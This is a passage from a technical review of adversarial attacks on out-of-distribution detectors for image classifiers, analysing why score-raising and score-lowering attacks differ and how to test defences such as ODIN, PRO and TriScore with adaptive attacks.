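
pₖ(αx) ≥ 1 − η

As α grows without limit, this probability tends to 1.

The proof uses the ray from the origin through x, which consists of the points αx for α ≥ 0. The regions are convex and finite in number, so beyond some point the ray stays in one of them. After that, each logit changes at a constant rate as α grows. For almost every x, one class has the highest rate, and its lead over every other class grows linearly with α. With two classes and a lead equal to α, the top probability is 0.73 at α = 1, 0.993 at α = 5 and 0.99995 at α = 10.

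This result favours the raising direction, because the classifier ends up certain along almost every ray. But it needs inputs of unlimited size, and image pixels have a maximum value. Hein and colleagues multiplied random noise images until a standard classifier was 99.9% confident. The median multiplier was 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 9.9 for CIFAR-100. When they clipped the enlarged images back to the valid range, confidence still exceeded 95% on more than 99% of them. With a multiplier of 8.1, however, clipping sets about 88% of the pixel values to the maximum. An attack at 8/255 makes a far smaller change, about 3% of the range for each value.

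The theorem holds for any number of classes, so it gives no reason for the gap to shrink on CIFAR-100. It guarantees a high MSP far along the ray but not a high energy score, because energy there roughly follows the largest logit, which falls if all the rates are negative. In the tests on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, however, the raising attack was about equally effective on both scores, leaving 3.76% for MSP and 3.24% for energy.

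Two experiments count against the theorem as an explanation of small-budget attacks. Hein and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to be uncertain on attacked noise, and its mean confidence on such noise fell from 1.000 to 0.112. The network still had ReLU layers, so ReLU layers do not force high confidence within a limited budget. The theorem also doesn't apply to the vision transformer, because its attention layers are not piecewise affine, yet the transformer has the same gap for MSP.

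### Saturated softmax outputs

The gradient of MSP nearly vanishes when the classifier is very confident. If class k has probability pₖ, the slope of pₖ with respect to its own logit is pₖ(1 − pₖ), which is 0.25 at pₖ = 0.5 and 0.0001 at pₖ = 0.9999. Many ID images start in this flat region. An attack that follows the gradient of MSP might therefore fail to lower their scores even though a suitable perturbation exists.

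PGD is less sensitive to small gradients than it may appear, because it uses only the gradient's signs, which don't depend on its size. Rounding is the main problem, because in 32-bit arithmetic a probability within about 3 × 10⁻⁸ of 1 becomes exactly 1, and part of the gradient disappears. With a single competing class, this happens once the top logit leads by about 17.

Energy has no such flat region, because its slopes with respect to the logits are the class probabilities, which always add up to 1. Saturation therefore should not give it a gap. On CIFAR-10, however, its gap is 17 points at 2/255, 28 at 4/255 and 18 at 8/255, so saturation cannot be the main cause there.

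Rounding could still add to the gap for MSP. Standard classifiers are less confident on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. Hein and colleagues measured a mean confidence on ID images of 0.751 and 0.949, respectively. Saturation should therefore be rarer on CIFAR-100 and the gap for MSP smaller, and the gap is indeed smaller. But MSP's advantage over energy under the lowering attack should also shrink, and at 8/255 it grows from 7 points on CIFAR-10 to 16 on CIFAR-100. The need to spread probability over many classes may explain that growth better than rounding does.

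Chen, Li and colleagues lower the scores of ID images using the cross-entropy to the uniform distribution, whose slope for the top logit, pₖ − 1/K, stays large at high confidence. Comparing that attack with one on MSP itself, on the same ID images, would be a simple and direct test of how much of the 27.89% comes from a weak attack.

### Margins from training

Cross-entropy training keeps rewarding a larger lead for the correct class, even after the classifier labels an image correctly. OOD images receive no such training. By the shift argument, however, a safety margin on ID images would not by itself make one attack more effective than the other. If ID images have a lead of 7 and OOD images a lead of 1, an attack that changes leads by 6 brings the two groups level whether it lowers the ID leads or raises the OOD leads. The margin makes the attacks differ in effectiveness only if training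 also makes the scores of ID images harder to move.

Stoica and colleagues measured something close to this by adding random noise to each image 25 times and recording how much its GEN score varied. OOD scores usually varied more on CIFAR-10, where ranking images by stability alone separated ID from OOD with an AUROC of 70.45%. The same ranking gave 34.35% on CIFAR-100, so ID scores usually varied more there. GEN's gap under attack follows the same pattern, falling from 22.5 points at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 to slightly below zero on CIFAR-100.

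This is the only one of the four explanations that correctly predicts the change between the datasets, but the evidence for it is indirect. Random noise and PGD both move the score in proportion to the size of its gradient when the changes are small. However, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, about 25/255 if it applies to pixel values, and a network may not behave linearly over that distance. CIFAR-100 also differs from CIFAR-10 in more than its number of classes, since it has a tenth as many training images per class and standard classifiers make many more errors on it.

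Energy fits this explanation less well. Adding the same number to every logit leaves cross-entropy unchanged, so training doesn't directly encourage energy to be stable on ID images. Its gap should therefore be smaller than MSP's, but it is larger at the two smaller budgets on CIFAR-10. The noise measurements on CIFAR-10 also show little difference in stability between the scores, with stability AUROCs of 83.06% for energy and 82.28% for MSP.

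Evidence for a wrong class also seems fragile under a different kind of perturbation. In *Perturb-and-Compare Approach for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples in Constrained Access Environments*, Lee, Byun and colleagues (2024) collected OOD images that CLIP, an image-text matching model, had confidently assigned to a class. They blended in other images and compared maps of the regions that supported each class. The map for the wrongly predicted class usually changed more than the map for the true class. However, blending changes an image much more than an 8/255 perturbation does, and it tends to destroy the false evidence, whereas a raising attack has to create it.

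Stoica and colleagues hypothesize that the decision boundaries between 100 classes are more complex and make undefended detectors more unstable. This would explain lower AUROCs on CIFAR-100, but not which attack direction does more damage. Their noise measurements allow a prediction for ImageNet, where the stability of GEN scores separates ID from OOD with an AUROC of only 38.44%. If stability determines the weaker direction, lowering ID scores should be the more damaging attack there, but their attack experiments cover only the two CIFAR sets.

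## How to test a detector in both directions

Defended detectors compute their scores in more steps than MSP or energy. Some add random noise to the image, some run a small optimisation before scoring, and some combine several signals. Any of these can make PGD fail without making the detector harder to fool, so a high AUROC under attack can mean either a strong defence or a weak attack. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about image classifiers.

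### What to report

A test report should specify which images the attacker perturbs, whether the attack aims to raise or lower their scores, and the limit on perturbation size. For each limit, it should give four AUROCs: on unaltered images, with ID scores lowered, with OOD scores raised, and with both at once.

Testing at one attack budget ε is not enough, because the ranking of defences can change with ε. Scionis and colleagues varied ε around the standard value for classifiers. On CIFAR-10, 17 defences moved at least five places in the ranking under the l2 norm, and on ImageNet all ten models moved at least two places under the l-infinity norm. They recommend plotting robustness against ε. For a detector with a fixed threshold, that means plotting both the share of ID images it still accepts and the share of OOD images it still rejects.

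These curves also help check the attack. With ε = 1, an attacker can turn any image into any other, so both curves must fall to zero if the detector accepts some images and rejects others. If a measured curve levels off above zero, the attack is failing.

### Attacking the whole defended score

An adaptive attack targets the score that the deployed detector compares with its threshold, computed with every step of the defence. For example, if a detector multiplies the energy score by a measure of stability, the tester has to attack the product, because an attack on energy alone may not change the stability measure.

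Some steps have no useful gradient. Rounding, for example, has a slope of zero almost everywhere. The tester can keep such a step when computing the score and replace it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. This technique is called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).

If the score depends on a random draw ω, such as added noise, the gradient changes from one draw to the next. The tester can average it over m draws:

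g = (1/m) Σᵢ ∇S(x + δ, ωᵢ)

This method is called expectation over transformation (EOT). Averaging matters because PGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry. Suppose the entry for one pixel value is normally distributed across draws, with a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.2. A single draw gives the correct sign about 60% of the time, an average of 25 draws about 89%, and an average of 100 draws more than 99%. Averaging also requires more computation, since 40 steps with 25 draws each take 1,000 gradient evaluations per image.

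The tester should also score the finished perturbation on new random draws. Otherwise, choosing the lowest of several noisy scores makes the attack look stronger than it is.

### When the adaptive attack is weaker

An adaptive attack sometimes does less damage than plain PGD on the undefended score, as when Stoica and colleagues used EOT against ROSS, their noise-based detector. This suggests that the adaptive attack is poorly optimised rather than that the detector is robust.

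Plain PGD and the adaptive attack search the same set of perturbations. If plain PGD finds one that lowers the defended score of an ID image to 0.3, the minimum defended score for that image is at most 0.3. An adaptive attack that only reaches 0.4 has therefore missed a perturbation known to exist, and others that neither attack found may lower the score further. Noisy gradients may explain the failure, but the detector is still vulnerable to the perturbations the attack missed.

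A simple remedy is to start the adaptive attack from the perturbation that plain PGD found. The tester can also run both attacks and keep the more damaging result for each image, which is the lower defended score for an ID image and the higher one for an OOD image.

### More steps and other kinds of attack

No fixed number of steps suits every attack, so the tester should increase the number of PGD steps until the AUROC stops falling, and should repeat the attack from several random starts. Scionis and colleagues combined several attacks that search for the smallest successful perturbation and compared the combination with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Under the l1 norm, their combination matched or beat AutoAttack on 8 of 13 defended classifiers with 4,000 passes through the model, and on all 13 with 12,000. Some of the attacks in their combinations needed only 100 to 200 passes,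 because further computation rarely improved the result.

Other attacks can expose misleading gradients. A gradient-free attack tests changes to the image and keeps those that move the score in the intended direction. A transfer attack creates the perturbation on a different model and then applies it to the defended one. Lyons Keenan and colleagues include transfer attacks in their tests of HALO. Both kinds of attack use less information than PGD with full access to the detector, so if either does more damage, the PGD result is unreliable.

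### The gap and the floor

Two numbers summarise the one-sided results. The gap is the difference between the AUROC under the score-lowering attack and the AUROC under the score-raising attack. The floor is the smaller of the two AUROCs.

A small gap on its own says little. PRO-GEN is a detector that searches around each image for a low GEN score before making its decision. Stoica and colleagues report these AUROCs for it on CIFAR-100, in percent:

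| Budget | ID scores lowered | OOD scores raised | Gap | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 50.33 | 51.45 | 1.12 | 50.33 |
| 4/255 | 24.03 | 22.78 | 1.25 | 22.78 |
| 8/255 | 3.71 | 3.93 | 0.22 | 3.71 |

The gap is smallest at 8/255, where the detector fails against both attacks. Both AUROCs are below 4% there, so the gap must be less than 4 points. Undefended MSP has a gap of 12.73 points in the same test but does better than PRO-GEN against both attacks.

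Reversing the detector's decisions would not fix an AUROC of 4%, because the detector would then be wrong on unaltered images, and its operator doesn't know which images an attacker has changed. A floor of 50% isn't useful either, because a detector that gives every image the same score has an AUROC of 50% under any attack, with no gap. Symmetric robustness therefore requires both a small gap and a floor well above 50%. How far above depends on how harmful the errors are. If the attacks find the true optima, the two-sided AUROC also can't exceed the floor.

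### Results at a fixed threshold

AUROC summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds, but a deployed detector uses only one. Two attacks can result in the same AUROC but cause different errors at that threshold, as in the earlier example with four ID and four OOD images.

FPR95 doesn't solve this problem, because it recalculates the threshold for each test. Suppose a threshold of 0.55 accepts 95% of unaltered ID images, and an attack lowers every ID score by 0.2. With ID as the positive class, the recalculated threshold is 0.35, which still accepts 95% of the attacked ID images. FPR95 rises because more OOD images score above 0.35 than above 0.55. The deployed detector would keep its threshold at 0.55, so it would accept no additional OOD images but reject many more ID images. With OOD as the positive class, the same problem arises when the attack raises OOD scores.

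A better method is to set the threshold on held-out, unaltered ID images. Gursoy and Mansard do this in their adaptive tests, with a threshold that rejects 5% of these images. The tester can then report the share of attacked ID images that the detector rejects and the share of attacked OOD images that it accepts.

### Two answers for a perturbed ID image

So far, the correct response to a perturbed ID image has been to accept it, but other researchers want the detector to reject it. Karunanayake and colleagues call the first goal robust OOD detection. They place work on the second under unified robustness, which covers methods that handle both OOD images and attacks on the classifier, either by classifying the attacked images correctly or by flagging them. Gursoy and Mansard treat rejection as the correct response. They use OpenOOD's interface for attack data to generate their test images,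 perturbing ImageNet images to fool the classifier, and count these images as OOD.

The two conventions calculate AUROC from different pairs of images:

- If the detector should accept the perturbed image, AUROC = P(S(perturbed ID) > S(OOD)).
- If the detector should reject it, AUROC = P(S(unaltered ID) > S(perturbed ID)).

A detector whose scores never change under perturbation keeps its AUROC under the first convention and gets 50% under the second. A detector can also reach an AUROC of 100% under both, for example if it gives every unaltered ID image a score of 0.9, every perturbed ID image 0.6 and every OOD image 0.3. But at any single threshold, this detector either accepts the perturbed images or rejects them, so it can satisfy only one convention.

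Which response is better depends on whether the classifier still gives the image the right label.

| Classifier's label | Detector accepts | Detector rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Correct result | False alarm |
| Wrong | Undetected error | Error caught |

An attack that lowers the detection score doesn't need to change the classifier's label, so rejecting the attacked image is often a false alarm. When an attack on the classifier succeeds, the label is wrong and rejecting the image prevents an error. "Adversarial robustness" is therefore ambiguous unless a paper states whether it counts rejecting an attacked image as a false alarm or a correct detection.

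### Sixteen detectors against attacks on the classifier

*Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-Hoc OOD Detectors* (Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) tested whether 16 post-hoc detectors would flag ID images perturbed by four attacks on the classifier. PGD and the single-step fast gradient sign method (FGSM) had budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR and 4/255 on ImageNet. DeepFool looks for the smallest change that alters the predicted class, and masked PGD can change one small patch of the image by any amount. PGD changed the predicted class of at least 99.88% of images on every dataset.

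The table gives AUROCs in percent for six of the detectors. An AUROC of 100% means that every perturbed image scores below every unaltered one.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, DeepFool | ImageNet, PGD | ImageNet, DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 43.62 | 86.85 | 4.08 | 60.76 |
| Energy | 39.61 | 84.71 | 0.12 | 63.79 |
| GEN | 41.75 | 85.98 | 0.21 | 62.96 |
| KNN | 69.18 | 85.84 | 55.74 | 58.09 |
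| Mahalanobis | 84.48 | 79.60 | 99.95 | 49.18 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 82.70 | 85.75 | 95.23 | 65.11 |

The ImageNet columns are for a ResNet-50 classifier, where energy gave nearly every image perturbed with PGD a higher score than the unaltered images. This is probably because PGD keeps increasing the classifier's loss after the label has changed, which makes the classifier very confident in a wrong class. DeepFool stops near the decision boundary, where two classes have similar probabilities, so MSP is low and the image is easier to flag. The result therefore depends heavily on when the attack stops.

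Lorenz and colleagues conclude that all 16 detectors perform inadequately, and that only the two based on Mahalanobis distance partly detect FGSM, PGD and masked PGD on ImageNet. The second conclusion overstates how well those two detectors work, since Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 52.93% against FGSM and relative Mahalanobis distance had 50.99% against masked PGD, both close to chance.

Mahalanobis distance's success against PGD also shows how the conventions conflict. A detector whose score drops sharply on perturbed ID images does well if it should flag them and badly if it should accept them. Mahalanobis distance did badly when Azizmalayeri and colleagues attacked ID images and counted accepting them as correct, but they used different networks and attacks, so the comparison is only suggestive.

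Lorenz and colleagues are not entirely consistent about whether a detector should flag a perturbed ID image. They adopt the definition under which the image remains ID, but reward detectors for flagging it. To distinguish perturbed images from unaltered ones, they add the condition that the classifier's decision must depend on different regions of the perturbed image. They checked this with Grad-CAM, which maps the regions that contribute to a decision. After DeepFool attacks, many of the maps looked very similar to those of the unaltered images, so the condition doesn't clearly identify every attack.

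They also propose a roadmap with four levels:

1. Test with strong attacks and settings that don't weaken them. They advise against FGSM because it takes only one step.
2. Go beyond ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, preferably to ImageNet-1K.
3. Develop a countermeasure and consider how an attacker could get around it, for example with BPDA.
4. Use adaptive attacks, or perturb OOD images until the detector accepts them.

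They encourage every detector developer to complete at least the first level and do not consider resistance to adaptive attacks the ultimate goal. That is reasonable for a general benchmark, but a claim of symmetric robustness requires at least the fourth level, the only one with attacks that raise the scores of OOD images. Their experiments attack the classifier without using the detector's gradient, so the results can't support such a claim for any of the 16 detectors.

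### TriScore and an attacker who knows the detector

Gursoy and Mansard built TriScore to catch attacks on the classifier. It combines three signals. The first is an energy score calculated after subtracting each class's average logit. The second measures how easily a small change in the features would erase the top class's lead over the next four. The third measures how much the class probabilities change when the image is mirrored or cropped.

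They standardise each signal on unaltered ID images, with high values indicating an unusual image. Call the standardised values z₁, z₂ and z₃. Each has a cut-off κ, the 90th percentile of ID values for energy and the 70th for the other two. With the sign reversed to match the convention used here, the score is

S = −Σⱼ wⱼzⱼ, where wⱼ = exp(rⱼ / 0.6) / Σᵢ exp(rᵢ / 0.6) and rⱼ = max(0, zⱼ − κⱼ)

If no signal exceeds its cut-off, all three have equal weight. If only one signal exceeds its cut-off, and it does so by 1.2, it gets a weight of about 0.79 and the other two get about 0.11 each.

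The main test used ten attacks on the classifier, including PGD, AutoAttack, DeepFool and the gradient-free Square attack. TriScore had the highest mean AUROC of the 16 detectors on all four networks, with 62.11% on ResNet-50, 72.04% on RegNet, 63.11% on ViT-B/16 and 65.91% on Swin-T. Some leads were small, such as its 0.44-point lead over GEN on Swin-T in a resampling analysis (95% interval from 0.07 to 0.82).

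These AUROCs make the detector look more useful than it is at a fixed threshold. When the threshold wrongly rejected 5% of ID images, TriScore caught 13.2% of the perturbed images on ResNet-50, 10.5% on RegNet, 6.4% on ViT-B/16 and 6.8% on Swin-T. Rejecting 5% of all images at random would catch about 5% of the perturbed ones.

The adaptive test was much harsher. The attacker had full access to TriScore and tried to make the classifier misclassify each image while raising the image's detection score, using 40 PGD steps with a budget of 4/255 on 2,000 ID images per network. Part of the second signal is a gradient, so the attack used BPDA and treated that part as a constant when computing the update. A weight λ set how much the attack prioritised evading the detector, and at λ = 0 the attack ignored the detector. The table shows the percentage of images that the classifier got wrong and the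 detector accepted, again at a threshold that rejects 5% of ID images.

| Network | λ = 0 | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.0 | 96.0 | 95.3 | 70.7 | 26.2 | 24.2 |
| RegNet | 44.7 | 97.2 | 97.1 | 87.4 | 17.6 | 14.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | 33.2 | 82.4 | 86.5 | 80.6 | 24.7 | 20.2 |
| Swin-T | 16.3 | 98.9 | 99.3 | 97.4 | 31.0 | 21.6 |

With the best λ for each network, the adaptive attack succeeded on 86.5% to 99.3% of images. Swin-T, which had appeared safest against the attack that ignored the detector, was the easiest to defeat. On three of the four networks, the adaptive attack at λ = 2 succeeded less often than the one that ignored the detector. A tester who tried only that value might have wrongly concluded that TriScore was robust.

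Gursoy and Mansard state that TriScore is not robust to this attacker, and they claim robustness only against attacks that ignore the detector. They ran each attack once, without restarts, so the true success rates could be higher. The perturbed images also evaded energy, MSP and GEN at least 99% of the time, although the attack targeted only TriScore.

Neither test measures symmetric robustness. A two-sided test lowers the scores of in-distribution images and raises those of out-of-distribution images, whereas the adaptive attack raises the scores of in-distribution images that the classifier gets wrong.

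## Scores that push the input one way: ODIN and PRO

ODIN and PRO are post-hoc detectors that change an image slightly before scoring it. ODIN takes one gradient step that raises the classifier's confidence, while PRO takes several steps that lower the detection score. Both use signed gradient steps, as PGD does, so each in effect runs a small attack on every image.

### ODIN: one step up

Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, make two changes to MSP. They divide the logits by a temperature T before applying softmax:

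S(x; T) = maxₖ exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

They also move the image one step of size s in the direction that raises this score:

x̃ = x + s · sign(∇ log S(x; T))

ODIN compares S(x̃; T) with the threshold. The predicted label still comes from the original image.

The temperature is usually 1,000, which makes the probabilities nearly equal. With three classes, the logits 5, 1, 0 give a score of 0.3343 and the logits 5, 4, 3 give 0.3337. At this temperature, the ranking of two images depends almost entirely on how far the top logit exceeds the average of the others, which is 4.5 in the first case and 1.5 in the second. This lead has no upper limit, so it can separate images that ordinary MSP scores at almost 1. Liang and colleagues found little further benefit from raising the temperature above 100.

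Like a single PGD step, ODIN's step raises log S(x; T) by about s times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. On a CIFAR-10 classifier, this sum tended to be larger for ID images than for most OOD images, even when the images had the same score. The step should therefore raise ID scores more.

For each OOD test set, Liang and colleagues tried 21 step sizes from 0 to 0.004 and kept the one with the lowest FPR95 on 1,000 held-out images from that set. For a DenseNet classifier on CIFAR-10, they mostly chose 0.0014, or 0.36/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. For cropped scenes from the LSUN dataset, the best step was 0 on all three of their CIFAR-10 networks, so ODIN changed only the temperature there.

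On unaltered images, the DenseNet's FPR95 fell from 34.7% with MSP to 4.3% when cropped Tiny ImageNet images were OOD, and its AUROC rose from 95.3% to 99.1%. AUROC rose only from 89.0% to 89.8% when the OOD images came from CIFAR-100, which is much closer to CIFAR-10.

Choosing the step size on the OOD set used for the test favours ODIN, since nobody has those images in advance. The ODIN paper calls the choice of tuning images unimportant, but in its own results FPR95 on resized Tiny ImageNet images rose from 7.5% to 14.9% when the step size was tuned on cropped LSUN images instead. *Generalized ODIN* (Hsu, Shen and colleagues, 2020) avoids the problem by fixing T at 1,000 and choosing the step size that gives ID validation images the highest average score.

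ODIN did much worse when Chen and colleagues ran it on the OpenOOD benchmark. With CIFAR-10 as the ID set, its average AUROC was 86.26%, 3.6 points below that of MSP, and it beat MSP only against MNIST. They argue that the perturbation makes the classifier falsely confident on near-OOD images, while its confidence on ID images is already so high that the perturbation hardly changes it. That can't be the whole explanation, because ODIN also did worse than MSP against SVHN, which is far-OOD (84.58% versus 91.46%). ODIN also differs from MSP in its temperature, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of the perturbation. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, the temperature generally improves separation more than the perturbation does.

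### PRO: several steps down

PRO stands for perturbation-rectified OOD detection. It takes an existing score g, such as MSP or GEN, and looks for the lowest value that g reaches near the image:

g*(x) = min g(x + δ), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ r

Chen and colleagues approximate this minimum with K signed gradient steps of size s:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − s · sign(∇g(xₜ))

PRO returns the smallest of g(x₀), g(x₁), …, g(x_K), where x₀ is the image as received. A step can overshoot, so the last value may not be the smallest. In experiments with large steps, many OOD scores rose even though each step followed the downhill direction. The algorithm has no projection, but its search radius is at most Ks because each of the K steps changes any input value by at most s.

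That radius is very small in practice. The example settings for GEN on CIFAR-10 are five steps of 0.001, applied to normalised images. Normalisation divides each pixel value by a standard deviation of about 0.25 on CIFAR, so the five steps move a pixel value by at most about 0.3/255. The attacks in the robustness tests move it by 2/255 to 8/255.

On unaltered CIFAR-10 images, PRO raised GEN's average AUROC by 1.5 points to 91.79% and cut its FPR95 by 11.4 points to 29.60%. MSP gained only 0.2 points in AUROC. Both scores got worse against MNIST. On CIFAR-100, GEN's AUROC rose by less than 0.2 points on both near-OOD and far-OOD images.

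PRO assumes that perturbations change OOD scores more than ID scores on average. Chen and colleagues define the change as the largest value of |g(x) − g(x + δ)| within the radius. This definition counts rises as well as falls, but PRO benefits only if OOD scores fall further than ID scores. Suppose an OOD image's MSP of 0.3 could rise to 0.9 or fall to 0.2, and an ID image's MSP of 0.99 could fall to 0.7. The OOD score has the larger possible change, 0.6 against 0.29, but the ID score falls further. Chen and colleagues also plot score shifts after a single downward step, which is more relevant evidence, and OOD scores did shift more in their CIFAR-10 plots.

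ODIN's premise looks like the reverse of PRO's, since a small step moves a score up or down by about the same amount. The two can be compatible because they concern different scores. The softmax output is saturated for most ID images at T = 1, so a small step barely lowers their MSP, but the output isn't saturated at T = 1,000.

Pushing down nevertheless did better in one comparison, even at a high temperature. PRO applied to temperature-scaled MSP averaged an AUROC of 91.48%, about five points above ODIN on the same networks. The example setting for this version of PRO on CIFAR-10 is also T = 1,000. If ODIN ran at a similar temperature in that test, the two differed mainly in the direction of the push.

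### A bound for adversarially trained classifiers

Adversarial training means training a classifier on perturbed images so that it still predicts the right labels. Chen and colleagues prove that a classifier that does this well also keeps its MSP high on perturbed ID images. Let E be an upper bound on the average worst-case cross-entropy loss over ID images x with labels y:

𝔼[max −log p_y(x + δ)] < E, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

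Reversing the sign gives 𝔼[min log p_y(x + δ)] > −E. The exponential function is convex, so by Jensen's inequality the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average. It follows that

𝔼[min p_y(x + δ)] > exp(−E)

The proof assumes that the correct class has the highest probability. The bound for MSP holds without this assumption, because the highest probability is always at least as large as the correct class's. An average loss of 0.1 guarantees an average worst-case MSP above 0.90, and a loss of 1 guarantees about 0.37. With ten classes, a loss of 2.3 guarantees only about 0.1, the lowest MSP possible. The paper also derives a similar bound for entropy.

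The bound concerns an average, so individual ID images can still score very low. It also doesn't cover OOD images. If adversarial training made OOD scores equally stable, the bound would still hold, but PRO would not benefit. An attacker can move an ID image by ε, and PRO's search can then move it a further r, so the bound covers PRO under attack only if the training budget is at least ε + r.

The experiments don't really test the bound either. Chen and colleagues chose their "robust" classifiers mainly from a ranking of robustness to common corruptions, such as noise and blur, rather than to adversarial attacks. On one of these classifiers, a compressed CIFAR-10 network called LRR, PRO cut GEN's FPR95 from 42.85% to 19.82% and raised its AUROC from 92.14% to 95.00%. This result, PRO's best on CIFAR-10, shows a benefit from robustness to corruptions rather than from a bounded adversarial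 loss.

### Which attack each detector should resist

Stoica and colleagues argue that each detector is incidentally robust to attacks that push scores the same way it does. In their account, ODIN offers some protection against score-maximising attacks because it raises scores, and PRO defends against score-minimising attacks because it lowers them. Each remains vulnerable to the opposite attack, which is their main argument for the noise-based ROSS.

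A short derivation, taken from neither paper, leads to the opposite conclusion for an ideal PRO that always finds the exact minimum. Let an attacker turn an OOD image x into x′ by changing each pixel value by at most ε. If the search radius r is at least ε, the clean image x lies within the region that PRO searches around x′. The minimum over that region can't be higher than the score at x:

g*(x′) ≤ g(x)

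So an attack that raises scores cannot lift the ideal PRO score of an OOD image above the image's clean base score. For example, if the clean image has a GEN score of −1.2 and the attack raises it to −0.1, ideal PRO still returns −1.2 or less.

The same argument applies in reverse to an ideal ODIN that finds the exact maximum. Its search around an attacked ID image would include the clean image, so a minimising attack could not push the ODIN score below the clean image's base score.

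Ideal PRO does not protect ID images in this way. If an attacker lowers an ID image's score within ε and PRO then lowers it within r, the two searches together cover a radius of ε + r. The score can therefore end up lower than it would without PRO.

The cap on OOD scores guarantees less than it might seem to, because PRO also lowers the scores of ID images that nobody has attacked. Under a maximising attack, ideal PRO's AUROC is at least

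P(g*(ID) > g(OOD))

which is the AUROC of the undefended score under an exact minimising attack of radius r. For GEN on CIFAR-10, ordinary PGD already brings that figure down to 72.01% at 2/255 and 26.04% at 8/255. The guarantee at 8/255 is therefore no better than 26%, though the actual AUROC could be higher.

### Small radii and approximate search

Neither detector comes close to the ideal version. When r is smaller than ε, the search no longer reaches the clean image, but it can still undo part of the attack. Moving back towards x by r leaves a perturbation of at most ε − r, so

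g*(x′) ≤ max g(x + δ), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε − r

An exact search thus reduces the attacker's effective budget by its radius r. With a radius of 0.3/255, an attack at 8/255 is at most as strong as one at 7.7/255. The same holds for ideal ODIN against attacks that lower the score.

Even this smaller guarantee requires an exact search. PRO follows the gradient for a few steps from the attacked image, but the direction that lowers the score fastest may not lead back to the clean image. The lowest score it finds may be well above the true minimum. ODIN takes only one step, towards the class the classifier currently predicts, and returns the resulting score even if it is lower than before.

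The account of Stoica and colleagues also has a plausible mechanism, although they don't spell it out. A strong minimising attack leaves an ID image near a minimum of the base score, where further steps down have little effect. PRO can still considerably lower the scores of the OOD images in the same test, because those images are unaltered. AUROC then rises even though PRO hasn't restored any ID scores.

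### Results under attack

The table gives AUROCs in percent from Stoica and colleagues, with the score-minimising attack first and the score-maximising attack second. Brackets show the change from the undefended score, which is MSP for ODIN and either GEN or fDBD for PRO.

| ID set | Detector | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PRO-GEN | 81.80 (+9.8) / 73.01 (+16.1) | 71.85 (+19.5) / 41.28 (+17.2) | 55.99 (+30.0) / 10.54 (+7.0) |
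| CIFAR-10 | PRO-fDBD | 82.65 (+6.4) / 74.88 (+5.4) | 72.38 (+13.5) / 47.59 (+4.1) | 54.11 (+18.6) / 19.62 (+1.8) |
| CIFAR-10 | ODIN | 69.08 (+0.6) / 52.57 (−5.2) | 50.43 (+1.7) / 25.85 (+0.8) | 24.81 (−3.1) / 5.62 (+1.9) |
| CIFAR-100 | PRO-GEN | 50.33 (+0.4) / 51.45 (+4.4) | 24.03 (+0.8) / 22.78 (−0.5) | 3.71 (0.0) / 3.93 (−1.9) |
| CIFAR-100 | PRO-fDBD | 58.93 (+4.2) / 50.76 (−0.5) | 38.82 (+5.9) / 28.38 (−2.0) | 15.18 (+4.2) / 9.31 (−1.7) |
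| CIFAR-100 | ODIN | 54.01 (+4.4) / 52.81 (+9.8) | 27.76 (−4.6) / 31.36 (+9.5) | 4.75 (−13.7) / 10.90 (+5.2) |

On CIFAR-10, PRO-GEN fits the claim about minimising attacks only at the largest budget, 8/255, where PRO raises GEN from 26.04% to 55.99% under the minimising attack but only from 3.51% to 10.54% under the maximising one. At 4/255 the two gains are nearly equal, and at 2/255 PRO helps more against the maximising attack.

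Most of PRO-GEN's asymmetry at 4/255 is already present in GEN without PRO. At that budget, the gap between the two attacks is 28.3 points for undefended GEN and 30.6 for PRO-GEN. PRO narrows the gap from 15.1 to 8.8 points at 2/255 but doubles it from 22.5 to 45.5 at 8/255.

PRO helps more at 2/255, as the derivation would suggest, because its radius is then a larger fraction of the attack's. But the cap on OOD scores can't explain the size of the gains. If PRO ran with the example settings, the cap would cut the attacker's budget by 0.3/255. Undefended GEN loses about 16 points for each additional 1/255 between 2/255 and 4/255, so that cut would account for only about five of the 17 points gained at 4/255. The gains may be larger because attacked OOD scores are unstable and fall quickly in many directions, not only back towards the clean image. PRO may also have used a much larger search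 radius.

The PRO-fDBD results support Stoica and colleagues more consistently. PRO-fDBD gains more under the minimising attack on both datasets at every budget, and on CIFAR-100 it does slightly worse than plain fDBD under the maximising attack. PRO-GEN barely helps against either attack on CIFAR-100, apart from a 4.4-point gain against the maximising attack at 2/255. That fits Chen and colleagues' finding that the same perturbation shifts ID scores more when the classifier has more classes.

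Stoica and colleagues swap ODIN's two CIFAR-100 results at 4/255 in their discussion. They give 31.36% for the minimising attack and 27.76% for the maximising one, and conclude that ODIN does worse under the maximising attack. Their table has the two values the other way round, and its FPR95 figures, 98.49% under the minimising attack and 97.53% under the maximising one, agree with that order. The table's values also suit their general argument better, because they show ODIN doing better under the maximising attack, which pushes the input in the same direction as ODIN does. On CIFAR-10, however, ODIN does far worse under the maximising attack at every budget.

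It is uncertain how much of ODIN's pattern comes from its upward step, because ODIN and the MSP baseline use different temperatures. Energy may be a fairer comparison, since neither energy nor ODIN at a high temperature has MSP's flat region. On CIFAR-100 at 4/255, ODIN does 7.3 points better than energy under the minimising attack and 8.6 points better under the maximising one, so its advantage over energy depends little on the attack's direction.

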